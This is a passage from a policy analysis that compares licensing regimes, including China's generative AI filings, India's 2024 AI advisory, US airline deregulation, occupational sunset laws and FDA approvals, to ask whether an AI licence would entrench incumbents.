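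A small company can also avoid much of the work by building on an approved model. In September and October 2026, 224 applications took this route, and 133 services went through the full procedure. This route keeps the market for applications open but does not increase competition at the frontier.

MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives an official count of 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. Very few of them can be training large models, and the count doesn't show how many will survive. Many products probably never go through the approval procedure. In July 2026, 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported that the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in one campaign, several times the number on the two official lists. Some of those products may have had approval but broken other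 rules.

### Foreign models in China

Foreign companies have fared much worse than Chinese start-ups. Trivium China found only 13 foreign multinationals in the registers in April 2025, accounting for 0.5% of the entries. None offered the Chinese public a rival to DeepSeek. IKEA had registered a shopping assistant and Amazon a customer service bot. Only Canva, an Australian design company, had registered a tool that other businesses could build on.

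Apple has had to rely on Chinese partners to offer Apple Intelligence, the AI features of its phones and computers, in China. It launched the features in other countries in October 2024. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reported in July 2026 that the Chinese version would use Baidu and Alibaba. The authorities had cleared Alibaba's models by October, but the service was still not available in mainland China, according to Tate (2026), in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*. Two years is far longer than the two to five months that Chinese developers usually wait, but Apple's negotiations with partners may account for some of the delay.

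For a time, the rules also seemed to restrict the use of foreign models in Chinese products. Under the February 2024 requirements, companies that built on someone else's model had to use one that had completed the filing process. Some readers took this as a ban on models such as Meta's Llama, while some lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it retrained the model enough. The May 2024 draft dropped the clause.

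The filing regime is at most part of the reason American models are largely absent from China. China blocked many foreign websites long before 2023, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. Chinese developers therefore have a home market of more than a billion people in which they rarely compete with the world's leading companies. A start-up in Hangzhou, for example, had to compete with Alibaba but not with OpenAI. Between countries, this is the reverse of entrenchment, because it protected the challengers.

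### India's two-week permission rule

India tried a similar approach in March 2024 and dropped it almost immediately. In late February, Google's Gemini chatbot had angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms in an advisory to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also told them to label the models' output as possibly unreliable and to report on their compliance within 15 days. The advisory did not define "under-tested", describe an application procedure or set a deadline for the government's answer. Its legal force was also doubtful, since an advisory is not a statute.

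Founders and investors reacted angrily. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz called it a travesty. Pratik Desai, whose start-up was training a cheap model to recognise crop pests and diseases, said he had been a fool to think he could bring generative AI to Indian farming.

On 4 March the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote that only large platforms would need permission and that start-ups would not. He did not say which platforms counted as large. He also described permission as a kind of insurance for platforms against lawsuits from consumers, which is the legal protection that critics of licences had objected to. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that still required labels but no longer required permission.

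The episode shows that a vague permission rule can alarm entrants before anyone enforces it. Gans had expected even a debate about licences to have this effect. The episode also shows how readily a government will offer small companies an exemption when they complain. The quick retreat suggests the complaints mattered, although an Indian general election was also only weeks away.

The episode can't show how the rule would have affected competition. There is no public record of the ministry granting or refusing permission under it, so there are no waiting times or refusal rates to compare with China's. The angry posts are evidence that people feared the rule, and some came from investors in the companies concerned. The episode also reveals little about India's position among AI powers. The companies most likely to need permission after 4 March were American ones such as Google, and a refusal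 would have deprived Indian users of a model without giving India one of its own.

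## US airline and occupational licences, and attempts to end them

From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly between US states. In those forty years it admitted no new trunk airlines (the large carriers on the main long-distance routes). Congress then abolished the Board.

### How the Board closed the market

An airline needed a certificate from the Board for every route. To get one, it had to prove that it was fit, willing and able to fly the route, and that the "public convenience and necessity" required the service. The necessity test protected existing airlines, since the Board could reject a safe and well-financed applicant simply because another airline already flew the route.

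Airlines operating in 1938 did not have to pass this test and received certificates for the routes they already served. Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, writes that Congress passed the law largely at the industry's request. Michael Levine was a former Board lawyer who wanted it abolished, so he is not a neutral witness, but the figures are hard to dismiss. Sixteen trunk airlines received certificates, and mergers had cut them to ten by 1976, although air travel had grown more than a hundredfold. The Board turned down nearly a hundred petitions for new service. It admitted some smaller local airlines after the Second World War, but Adams (1977), in *Statement of Brock Adams, Secretary, United States Department of Transportation*, told senators that these accounted for only about 10% of domestic passenger travel.

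The Board could also keep a company out without ruling on its case. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly coast to coast for $79. According to Levine's *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, the Board gave the application a low priority because the flights would duplicate existing service, left it unheard for three years, and then dismissed it under a rule that applications expired after that time. World applied again at $89, when the regular fare was $174. In the early 1970s the Board went further and refused for almost six years to hear any application to change routes, according to *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?* by Alfred Kahn, an economist who later chaired the Board.

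Under the main proposals for AI licences, an AI office would judge whether a model is safe, not whether the market needs another one, so it would lack the Board's easiest ground for refusal. But it could still leave applications undecided, as the Board did with World's. OpenAI's 2026 proposal guards against this by letting a developer release its model if the government misses a deadline.

### What closed entry did to fares and profits

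The Board had no authority over flights within a single state. California and Texas were large enough to support airlines that flew only within the state. These airlines did not need the Board's certificates, but they flew the same kinds of aircraft as the airlines that did. Levine compared the two groups in 1965, and the economist William Jordan did so in a 1970 book. The fares below come from Levine's 1976 article and, for Florida, from a 1977 debate.

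| Route | Fare within the state | Fare set by the Board |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles to San Francisco, 1976 | $22.50 | $44 |
| Dallas to San Antonio, 1976 | $25, or $15 at nights and weekends | $37 |
| Miami to Orlando, 1977 | $18 | $36 |

Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, concludes that regulation let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100% more than they could have without it. Kennedy, Casey and colleagues (1977), in *Competition in the Airlines*, argued about the reasons. Senator Edward Kennedy, who was promoting reform, pointed out that Pacific Southwest, a Californian airline, put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60% of them, or about 95 per flight. American Airlines put 121 seats in the same plane and filled 55%, or about 67. American's president, Albert Casey, replied that the intrastate airlines served no food, but he put the cost of food at about $4, much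 less than the gap in fares.

A better objection is that the intrastate airlines had picked easy routes, with heavy traffic between big cities. Jordan examined the three busiest Californian routes, where both groups flew, and found that the intrastate airlines filled more seats because they matched their schedules more closely to demand. GAO, Congress's audit office, also checked a separate estimate of what fares on busy routes would have been with less regulation, and found its methods generally valid. Regulation did raise fares, though by how much is open to argument.

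The protected trunk airlines nevertheless made an average of only 3% on equity in the first half of the 1970s, by Kahn's figures. The Board controlled fares but not schedules, so airlines competed for passengers by adding flights, legroom and better meals until their costs had risen to meet the fares. Jordan adds that aircraft makers sold more planes as a result, and that unions could win higher wages because no cheaper airline could enter. A leading AI company could likewise report poor profits even while a licence kept out its competitors, if chip makers and star researchers collected most of the gains.

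### How Congress ended the licence

In the spring of 1976, Levine thought deregulation was unlikely because the airlines, aircraft makers and regulators all had too much to lose. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act two and a half years later, in 1978.

Before closing the Board, Congress changed the test so that a new domestic service only had to be "consistent with" the public convenience and necessity. Applicants still had to prove that they were fit to fly, but opponents now had to prove that a new service would be against the public interest. Adams had asked for this reversal of the burden of proof the year before. Congress also gave the Board deadlines. After a full hearing, the examiner's decision became final if the Board failed to rule within 90 days of it. An airline that held a route without flying it could lose its exclusive hold to the first qualified applicant.

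Congress then set dates on which the Board's powers over domestic passenger flights would expire.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 1981 | The public convenience and necessity test ended |
| 1 January 1983 | Control of fares ended |
| 1 January 1984 | The Board's report on whether it should continue fell due |
| 1 January 1985 | The Board closed |

Airlines had been free to enter routes for two years before anyone had to argue about whether the Board should survive. Restoring the old system would have required a new law and taken routes away from airlines already flying them.

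The incumbents did win a concession. From 1979 to 1981 an airline could add one route a year almost automatically, but only if it already held a certificate or was a fairly large intrastate carrier. Each incumbent could also shield one of its routes from the scheme each year. Adams had warned that a similar provision in an earlier bill might be a barrier to completely new airlines.

The reform opened the market only to American companies. Foreign airlines still could not carry passengers between American cities. For international routes, Congress kept the stricter test that the public convenience and necessity must require the service. A country can thus remove a barrier to entry for its own companies while keeping barriers for foreign ones.

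Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, uses airline deregulation as evidence against Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. A rich and well-organised industry fought deregulation and lost, and the Board, after initially resisting, promoted its own abolition. Levine argues that Congress made an honest mistake in regulating airlines during the Depression, when competition seemed to be ruining companies everywhere, and corrected it once experience in California and Texas had shown the harm it did. One exception does not refute Stigler, who wrote only that regulation serves the industry "as a rule", but the United States also deregulated stockbrokers' commissions and began to deregulate road haulage, Stigler's own example, at about the same time.

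Reformers' ability to compare prices with those of unlicensed competitors seems to have mattered a great deal, because voters could understand the difference. A national AI licence might leave no unlicensed domestic developers for such a comparison, although reformers could use foreign ones.

### New airlines and fewer airlines

New airlines soon appeared. One of them, People Express, was gone by 1986 under pressure from the big carriers, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Deregulation and Its Consequences*. Levine had predicted in 1976 that deregulation would bring many more airlines, each serving fewer routes. In the 1977 debate, Edwin Colodny, the president of Allegheny Airlines, predicted instead that a few carriers would dominate the industry.

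Colodny was closer to the truth. Delta merged with Northwest in 2008 and United with Continental in 2010. In 2013 Colodny's old company, by then called US Airways, merged with Casey's American. Large airlines had advantages that no regulator gave them, such as networks built around hub airports, frequent-flyer schemes and long leases on scarce airport gates.

An industry can therefore become concentrated without a licence that restricts entry, which supports Vipra and Korinek's view that the frontier AI market would tend towards concentration by itself. Looking at which companies are in a market reveals more about a licence's effect than counting them. Southwest, which could fly only within Texas until the law changed, became one of the four largest airlines in the country. Under the old Board, it would probably have stayed a small local airline.

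### Sunset laws for occupational licences

Some recent AI bills carry expiry dates, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term. American states have tried expiry dates on a much larger scale, in the licensing requirements for jobs such as barber, nurse and funeral director. Getting a licence usually requires training, fees and an exam. Plemmons and Timmons (2021) report in *Occupational Licensing* that the share of American workers who need a licence rose from about 5% in the early 1950s to almost 22% in 2019.

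In 1976 Colorado became the first state to pass a general sunset law, and 35 others followed. Colorado's lawmakers declared that regulatory agencies "tend to become unnecessarily restrictive". Under the law, each licensing board expires on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it. Before that date, a separate office studies whether the public still needs the board and recommends the least restrictive regulation that would protect the public. *The Sunset Process*, a summary of the law, explains that a board that isn't renewed has one year to wind up its affairs.

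The results disappointed reformers. *Regulatory Administration and Governance*, published by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, says the reviews mostly led to administrative changes instead of closures. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched forty years of records and found only eight cases in which a state stopped licensing an occupation.

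| Occupation and state | Year | How the licence ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturopaths, Virginia | 1972 | State dropped it, with four licensees left | Bill to restore it failed |
| Private investigators, Colorado | 1977 | Court ruling | Voluntary licence from 2011 |
| Watchmakers, Wisconsin | 1979 | State abolished the board | – |
| Funeral directors, Colorado | 1981 | Repeal after a sunset review | Repeated attempts to restore it |
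| Watchmakers, Minnesota | 1983 | Repeal, with fewer than 100 left | – |
| Barbers, Alabama | 1983 | State dropped it | Restored in 2013 |
| Egg candlers, Colorado | 1994 | Repeal after a sunset review | – |
| Interior designers, Alabama | 2004 | Court ruling | Protection of the job title only |

Thornton and Timmons mention a sunset review as the cause in only two of these cases, both in Colorado. Egg candling (checking eggs by holding them up to a light) and watchmaking in Minnesota were already shrinking trades, and Virginia had only a handful of naturopaths. Licences tended to end when a court intervened or when hardly anyone was left to defend them, and neither is likely to happen soon to an AI licence held by some of the richest companies in the world.

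Most reviews recommended keeping the licence, and legislatures usually ignored those that did not. Hawaii's auditor advised the state at least three times to stop licensing barbers and beauty workers, and lawmakers renewed the licences each time. Maryland's reviewers recommended in 1982, 1992 and 2012 that the state stop licensing foresters. About half the states with sunset laws later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much time and money.

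### Why licensees defend renewal so hard

The usual explanation is that each licence holder has a lot to lose, while each customer would save only a little on a haircut. The people who would gain most from repeal are those kept out of the trade, but many of them have gone into other work and don't think of themselves as excluded.

Thornton and Timmons add a subtler reason, from the economist William White. When a state introduces a licence, it normally exempts people already in the trade. Their number falls only as they retire, so earnings rise slowly. When the state abolishes a licence, newcomers can start at once and earnings may fall immediately. Licensees therefore fight harder to keep a licence than they did to get it. Similarly, an AI licence that exempted existing models might benefit incumbents little at first, but they could have a great deal to lose by the time it came up for renewal.

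Licence holders also spend money to qualify. A 2012 Indiana bill would have stopped the licensing of barbers and cosmetologists, among others. Cosmetologists had already completed 1,500 hours of training that newcomers would no longer need. Critics warned that beauty schools would leave the state and that Indiana would lose more than $1 million in licence fees. The sponsor withdrew the bill after a week. An AI licence would similarly give incumbents allies among auditors, testing companies and an agency that depends on fees.

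But incumbents do not always want their competitors licensed. Cosmetologists in Alabama supported licences for barbers, while Virginia's medical society opposed licences for naturopaths because they might make naturopaths look more like doctors. Makers of open-weight models worry that their models will look worse without an official seal of approval, which closed models can earn under the federal review framework of August 2026 but open-weight models cannot.

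### Why the airline board closed and most others survived

Both Congress and Colorado made expiry automatic, which is stronger than a duty to review because the licence ends if lawmakers do nothing. Anyone who can block a renewal bill can therefore end the licence. In 2019 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a bill to continue licensing people who manage homeowners' associations, and the licence lapsed. But the record in other states suggests that automatic expiry does little if lawmakers renew licences out of habit.

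The airline law worked better because Congress decided in 1978 that the licence should end. Colorado's lawmakers only set a date for deciding, and each board kept its full powers until then. Congress also removed controls on entry first and the agency last, so that new competitors could establish themselves before the agency closed. An AI law could phase out licensing in a similar way by gradually narrowing the group of models that need a licence.

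Lawmakers can shift the burden of proof in individual licence applications or when the whole licensing law comes up for renewal. Congress shifted it in individual airline applications, but only on the question of whether the market needed another airline. Applicants always had to prove that they were fit to fly. If the purpose of an AI licence is to prevent a disaster, making the regulator prove harm before every release of a dangerous model would be reckless. At renewal, though, lawmakers could reasonably ask the law's defenders to show that it still prevents harm that a milder rule would not.

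An independent reviewer seems to help most before a licence exists. Colorado's office also studies proposals for new licences, and Institute for Justice's *Colorado Consistently Produces Some of the Nation’s Strongest Sunrise Reports* finds that occupational groups often asked for a licence between 1985 and 2017 but seldom got one. The institute is a law firm that campaigns against licensing, so it could be expected to praise a sceptical reviewer. Once a licence exists, even this office can come to support it. It advised against licensing landscape architects in 1995, 2002 and 2005, but the state licensed them anyway, and the office later recommended continuing the licence until 2028, according to *Colorado's Sunset Review Recommendations* (2017). The Civil Aeronautics Board had no independent reviewer. It assessed itself, and reformers were lucky that its leaders by then wanted it to close.

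A renewal date ten years away would come too late for most AI entrants, which need a licensing decision before their models are out of date. Deadlines for individual decisions would help them more than a sunset clause, which is better suited to stopping a temporary rule from lasting forty years.

### When the public still needs the licence

A sunset clause can also remove a protection that people need. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981, and its reviewers repeatedly advised against starting again, because they saw "no evidence that a licensing board could improve existing oversight". In October 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose. The following year the legislature voted to bring the licence back.

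Colorado had also lacked routine inspections of funeral homes, which might have caught the problem sooner than an exam for funeral directors. The best reply to the objection is that a state can stop controlling who enters a trade and still supervise how they work. Airline deregulation shows that this can be done. By the 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration regulated safety instead of the Board, so closing the Board left the safety rules in place. Congress also ordered a yearly report on whether deregulation was making flying more dangerous, and it replaced the Board's support for small towns with direct subsidies.

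An AI licence would be harder to divide in this way, because its safety test would be the barrier to entry. Inspecting a model after release is also a weak substitute when nobody can recall its weights. Lawmakers could instead replace an expiring licence with a lighter requirement, such as a duty to register and test each model that gives regulators no power to refuse permission.

The sunset record also suggests that lawmakers rarely let a popular protection lapse on purpose, since they usually renew even the licences that reviewers think useless. But a protection can still lapse by accident. In July 2023 a federal programme that required chemical plants to guard against terrorists expired because the Senate did not vote in time, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. A wind-up year like Colorado's would have given Congress time to fix that mistake. A similar delay in an AI law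 would make a sudden gap in protection less likely, but it would also shield incumbents from competition for another year.

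## US approval of drugs, medical devices and e-cigarettes

Many people who propose an AI licence have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. The agency runs separate approval systems for drugs, medical devices and tobacco products, which affect competition in different ways. Review is faster for the first drug for a disease than for later ones, but slower for the first medical device of its kind. Five companies own all the e-cigarettes that are legal to sell in the United States, but by one estimate most e-cigarettes in the country are illegal.

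Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered FDA-style regulation of AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use "approval regulation" to mean licensing that depends on experiments the applicant must carry out. They thought that simply copying the FDA would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, the harms may spread, and several companies may help build and run one model. A drug, by contrast, is a known molecule that a patient takes in a known dose. These problems mainly affect safety testing, but they also matter for competition, because a regulator that cannot define the product will struggle to tell a newcomer what to prove.

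### Why Congress required approval for drugs

In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a drug for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence that a new drug was safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to block it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress also required clinical trials to show that a drug worked, and extended the time limit to 180 days.

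Few licensing systems have produced as clear a benefit as US drug approval did with thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, turned down the application to sell the drug in the United States. It caused 17 abnormal births there and thousands in other countries.

### Large companies and early drugs

The stricter rules also changed which companies could afford to look for new drugs. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) measured the research productivity of companies of different sizes, using trends in Britain to estimate what would have happened in the United States without the FDA's rules. Productivity collapsed at small American companies. It fell only a little at the largest ones, which apparently benefited overall because they had fewer competitors and sold more. Salop and Scheffman had described this effect in theory, showing how a rule that raises every company's costs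 can leave the dominant one better off.

Britain also tightened its drug reviews after thalidomide, though less severely, so Thomas's comparison probably measures only the extra effect of the American rules. It also depends on the two countries' drug industries having been otherwise similar. But it helps answer the most common objection, that chemists everywhere were running out of easy discoveries.

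Approval can also favour the first companies to enter a market, whatever their size. In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010) measured how long the FDA took to review 1,080 new drugs that were submitted between 1950 and 2006 and eventually approved. Later drugs for a disease waited longer than earlier ones. A drug one standard deviation later in the order of entry, on a logarithmic scale, had an expected wait 3.6 months longer. The pattern held throughout the period, and the 1962 law seems to have strengthened it.

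Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues conclude that demand from patients is a likelier cause of this advantage than companies' influence over the agency. Company influence would also be expected to produce an advantage, but one that depended on which company was applying, and this one depended mainly on the disease. People with an untreated disease want the first drug urgently, and an agency that depends on public support has reason to hurry. By the time a fourth drug arrives, patients already have a treatment, and the agency can be more careful.

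The sample leaves out drugs that the FDA never approved, so it cannot show whether later companies also gave up more often. Even so, AI licensing could carry a similar risk. A licensing office might quickly review the first model with a valuable capability and take longer to review a cheaper model with the same capability, which would give the incumbent several extra months without any lobbying.

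Deadlines are the obvious remedy for slow reviews, but they can affect the quality of decisions. The FDA has had target dates for drug reviews since 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees. It has approved an unusual number of drugs just before those dates, and their record on the market has differed from that of drugs approved at other times. The fee law also did not change the advantage of early drugs.

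### Letting later companies rely on the first company's evidence

Before the Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984, a company that wanted to copy a modern drug often had to prove again that it was safe and effective, even though doctors had been prescribing the original for years. The Act removed most of this burden. A generic maker now has to show that its product has the same active ingredient and dose as the original, and that the body absorbs it in the same way. The FDA then relies on its earlier finding that the original is safe and effective.

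Producing the evidence for a new drug can cost more than a billion dollars, while a generic application may cost no more than a few million. To preserve the incentive to run the original trials, the law generally makes generic companies wait five years after the first approval before they can submit a generic application, and patents often keep them off the market for longer.

Generics made up roughly 20% of American prescriptions in 1984 and now make up about 90%. The Act was only one cause of this growth. Many important patents also expired in those decades, and state laws and insurers encouraged pharmacists to dispense the cheaper version. But few of these generics would have reached pharmacies if each had needed its own clinical trials.

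A similar rule for AI would work best for exact copies. If two companies run the same open-weight model on their own servers, there is little reason for both to repeat the tests on the model itself. China already has a simpler procedure for applications built on an approved model. The rule would work less well for models trained by different companies, because they can get equal scores on a test and still behave differently when somebody tries to misuse them.

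Biological medicines, made in living cells, are a closer comparison for separately trained models because one company's version is never quite identical to another's. A quarter of a century after Hatch–Waxman, Congress created a shorter route for these near-copies, known as biosimilars (Grabowski, Long and Mortimer, 2011), but made their manufacturers wait 12 years after the original's approval.

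A waiting period of that length would be too long for AI. Followers are two to seven months behind the leaders, so even one year of exclusive rights to safety evidence would last longer than the lead it was supposed to reward. AI companies also have other reasons to test their models, and testing costs far less than training, so a short period or none at all might be enough.

A more basic limit of Hatch–Waxman as a remedy for entrenchment is that it lets many companies sell older drugs cheaply but does not make new ones easier to invent. An AI equivalent would similarly increase competition behind the frontier, where there is already plenty.

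### Why the first medical device waits longest

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. In class I, which covers simple items, a company usually only has to register its factory. A class II device generally needs clearance, which a company gets by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Class III covers new or dangerous devices, such as heart valves, and requires full approval with clinical evidence.

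Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first class III device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next one, the reverse of the pattern in drugs. This implies a review of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. The data covered 847 approvals of 249 kinds of device between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

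Stern found that a technology's novelty had little to do with its longer review. Reviews took longer because neither the applicant nor the FDA knew what evidence the agency would want. In nine cases the FDA later published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would judge one. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that review times for later applicants then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Some of that improvement might have come anyway, since an agency probably writes guidance once it has already learned a lot about a device. Still, if the guidance caused even half of the reduction, it shortened reviews by about three months, and the FDA had to write only nine documents.

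The wait discourages small companies from making pioneering devices. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that private companies with revenues below $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices in Stern's data but only 7% of the pioneering ones. It estimates that the extra delay costs a pioneer $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring such a device to market.

If an AI licence worked like this, it would be hardest on the leading companies, because they would usually be the first to apply with a new kind of model. A follower three months behind could catch up entirely while the leader and the agency worked out what to test. But an entrant that was first with a new kind of model would face the same delay, with less money to survive it. And if the law exempted models already on sale, the first newcomer, rather than the leaders, would have to help the agency work out what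 to test.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some devices

The best evidence on how approval affects entry comes from devices that the FDA moved to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared each type of device that was moved with similar types that were not, before and after the change. Twelve types moved from class III to class II on the FDA's own initiative, and many more moved from class II to class I. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, which makes it more likely that the new rules caused any later differences between them.

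| Outcome | From class III to class II | From class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| New companies entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change | Down |

A typical class III device type had attracted one new company every ten years, so the 600% increase meant only about seven per decade. The two entry figures come from different records, the first from FDA applications and the second from patents. Established companies also moved into the newly relaxed categories.

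Inexperienced companies gained most when devices moved from class III to class II. Rogers ranked companies by how much time they had previously spent in FDA reviews. After such a move, the least experienced quarter submitted about 850% more new devices, and the most experienced quarter about 50% more. The least experienced companies had submitted fewer devices to begin with, which exaggerates the contrast, but the result fits Salvador's evidence that regulators ask less of companies they know.

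The newcomers also did not simply become suppliers of ideas to the incumbents, which is what Gans feared would happen to AI start-ups. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants that applied after the rules for their devices changed in 2008. Only one was a subsidiary, and larger companies bought only two of the 20 over the following 13 years.

The fall in prices is less certain. The estimate is based on 15 types of device that Rogers could link to particular outpatient procedures, using a language model to match them. When human coders did the matching, the estimated fall was closer to 13%.

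The safety result is surprising, and Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution gives good reasons to treat it carefully in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the paper. He points out that the FDA's database of injuries took in more kinds of reports during the 1990s, when many of the devices changed class, which could distort a comparison between devices whose makers reported under different rules. Rogers uses other measures to allow for such changes and still finds an improvement in safety. Fiedler also doubts that the results for devices moved out of class III would apply to those that remain there, since the FDA moved the ones it thought least risky. He accepts the finding on competition, that a change of class can greatly affect entry.

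If safety did improve, lawsuits may be the reason. In the 1990s, a company whose class II device had FDA clearance could often cite that clearance as a defence when an injured patient sued. It lost this defence when the device moved to class I. Rogers finds that large companies then put more effort into safety, while small ones, which could escape a big judgment through bankruptcy, responded less. This supports the complaint that a licence can weaken lawsuits, and it suggests that a country relying on lawsuits alone would need to require small developers to carry insurance.

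The age of a type of device also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a device from class III to class II stops making injuries more serious once its type has existed for about 30 years, and that a move from class II to class I does so after about 63 years. By then, engineers know how the device fails. Better models replace frontier AI models within a few months, so this research gives little support for relaxing the rules at the frontier. It supports relaxing them for models that have been widely used for some time, provided that their dangers become apparent in ordinary use.

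### The approval system for e-cigarettes

Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009. A company now needs a written order from the agency before it can sell a new tobacco product. The law, described in FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*, requires the agency to decide whether the sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency weighs the benefit to smokers who might switch against the harm to people, especially teenagers, who might otherwise never have used nicotine.

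Tobacco products that were on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007 can be sold without permission. This exempted existing cigarette brands but not nearly all e-cigarettes, which arrived later. The exemption lapses if the manufacturer changes the product in any way, but it has stayed valuable far longer than an exemption for an AI model would, because a cigarette from 2007 still sells well today. The law made it harder to sell an e-cigarette than a cigarette, although smoking kills nearly half a million Americans a year.

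The FDA extended the requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016, and a court later made it set an application deadline of 9 September 2020 for products already on sale. By then companies had submitted applications for more than 6 million e-cigarette products, according to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *The Food and Drug Administration Needs To Improve the Premarket Tobacco Application*). Bret Koplow, acting head of the FDA's tobacco centre, wrote in May 2026 that it had acted on applications for nearly 27 million tobacco products in five years (*CTP Acting Director Statement*).

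The FDA has authorised very few of the e-cigarettes submitted to it. HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit Flavored Vapes for Adults* (2026) counted 45 legal e-cigarettes in May, and the convenience-store association NACS (2026) reported three more in August, for a total of 48. The success rate looks even worse than it was because each combination of flavour and strength counts as a separate product. For the same reason, the 48 products, which come from five companies, offer fewer than 48 real alternatives.

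| Company and brand | Owner | First authorised e-cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds Vapor (Vuse) | British American Tobacco | October 2021 |
| Logic | Japan Tobacco | March 2022 |
| NJOY | Altria, since 2023 | April 2022 |
| Juul Labs | Independent of the large tobacco companies | July 2025 |
| Glas | Independent | March 2026 |

Three of the five belong to multinational tobacco companies. The FDA also refused large companies, turning down several menthol products from R.J. Reynolds and repeatedly rejecting Imperial Brands' blu brand. But a large company can cope better with a refusal. Vaping360's *FDA Authorizes Vuse Alto, the Most Popular Tobacco Industry Vape* (2024) reports that R.J. Reynolds kept selling its refused menthol pods while it fought the decision in court.

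NJOY's history shows what a licence can be worth. It was an independent company when the FDA first authorised one of its products. Eleven months later Altria, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, bought it for $2.75 billion. Vaping360's *FDA Authorizes First Menthol Vapes* reports that Altria also promised the sellers another $250 million if the FDA authorised a particular menthol pod, and the FDA authorised it in June 2024. Gans had expected a start-up to sell itself because it could not get through the approval process, whereas NJOY sold itself after getting through, probably at a much better price. The market still lost an independent competitor.

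### An unpublished standard and a missed deadline

The FDA refused many applications to sell flavoured e-cigarettes under a standard that appeared in no regulation. Makers had to show that their flavoured products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. In August 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a group of these refusals because the agency had imposed the standard without the public consultation that the law requires (LAW.co's *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026)). Those refusals covered more than 1.2 million flavoured products, and the court thought the standard amounted to a "de facto ban", according to Anderson (2026), in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*.

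By that time the FDA had authorised its first fruit flavours, two pods from Glas. An agency memo that came out in June indicated that they were not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured products, ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reported. The agency may have had other good reasons to approve them. But the companies it had refused for lack of the same evidence, some of which had surely closed by then, could fairly ask what had changed.

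Congress also required the FDA to decide within 180 days, and Altria (2026) says in a lawsuit that the agency has never complied. Altria is not neutral, but GAO's *Tobacco Products* (September 2026) also recommended that the FDA track how long its reviews take. The Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of the agency, credits the FDA with cutting the backlog by about 70% in 2025. The FDA faces no penalty for missing the deadline, and the applicant still has no permission. The deadlines in the airline law of 1978 and in OpenAI's 2026 proposal have more force.

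### Sales outside the legal market

Customers also bought e-cigarettes that the FDA had not authorised. *Most E-Cigarettes Sold in the U.S. Are Illegal*, which summarises a GAO report, says that more than 6,000 e-cigarette products were on sale in June 2024, and that the FDA had authorised only 39 by December 2025. In *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them* (2026), Richard Burr, a former senator from the tobacco state of North Carolina, puts the illicit share of e-cigarettes in the country at 86%. Burr wants the FDA to approve more products, so his figure may be too high, but GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026) confirms that the illegal trade is large.

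Much of the illegal US e-cigarette market consists of imports from China. The FDA has refused products from several companies based in Shenzhen, and in June 2026 it proposed a rule to make illegal foreign products easier to identify. The agency has much less power over a manufacturer in Shenzhen than over one in North Carolina, because the Shenzhen manufacturer's owners and equipment are out of its reach.

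A strict licence can therefore leave a few large companies in control of the legal market while most sales take place outside it. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds, which together own most of the best-known legal brands, have gone to court to overturn the FDA's rule on applications. They complain that it delays their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market (Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*). In late September 2026 the FDA announced that it was considering changes to the rule.

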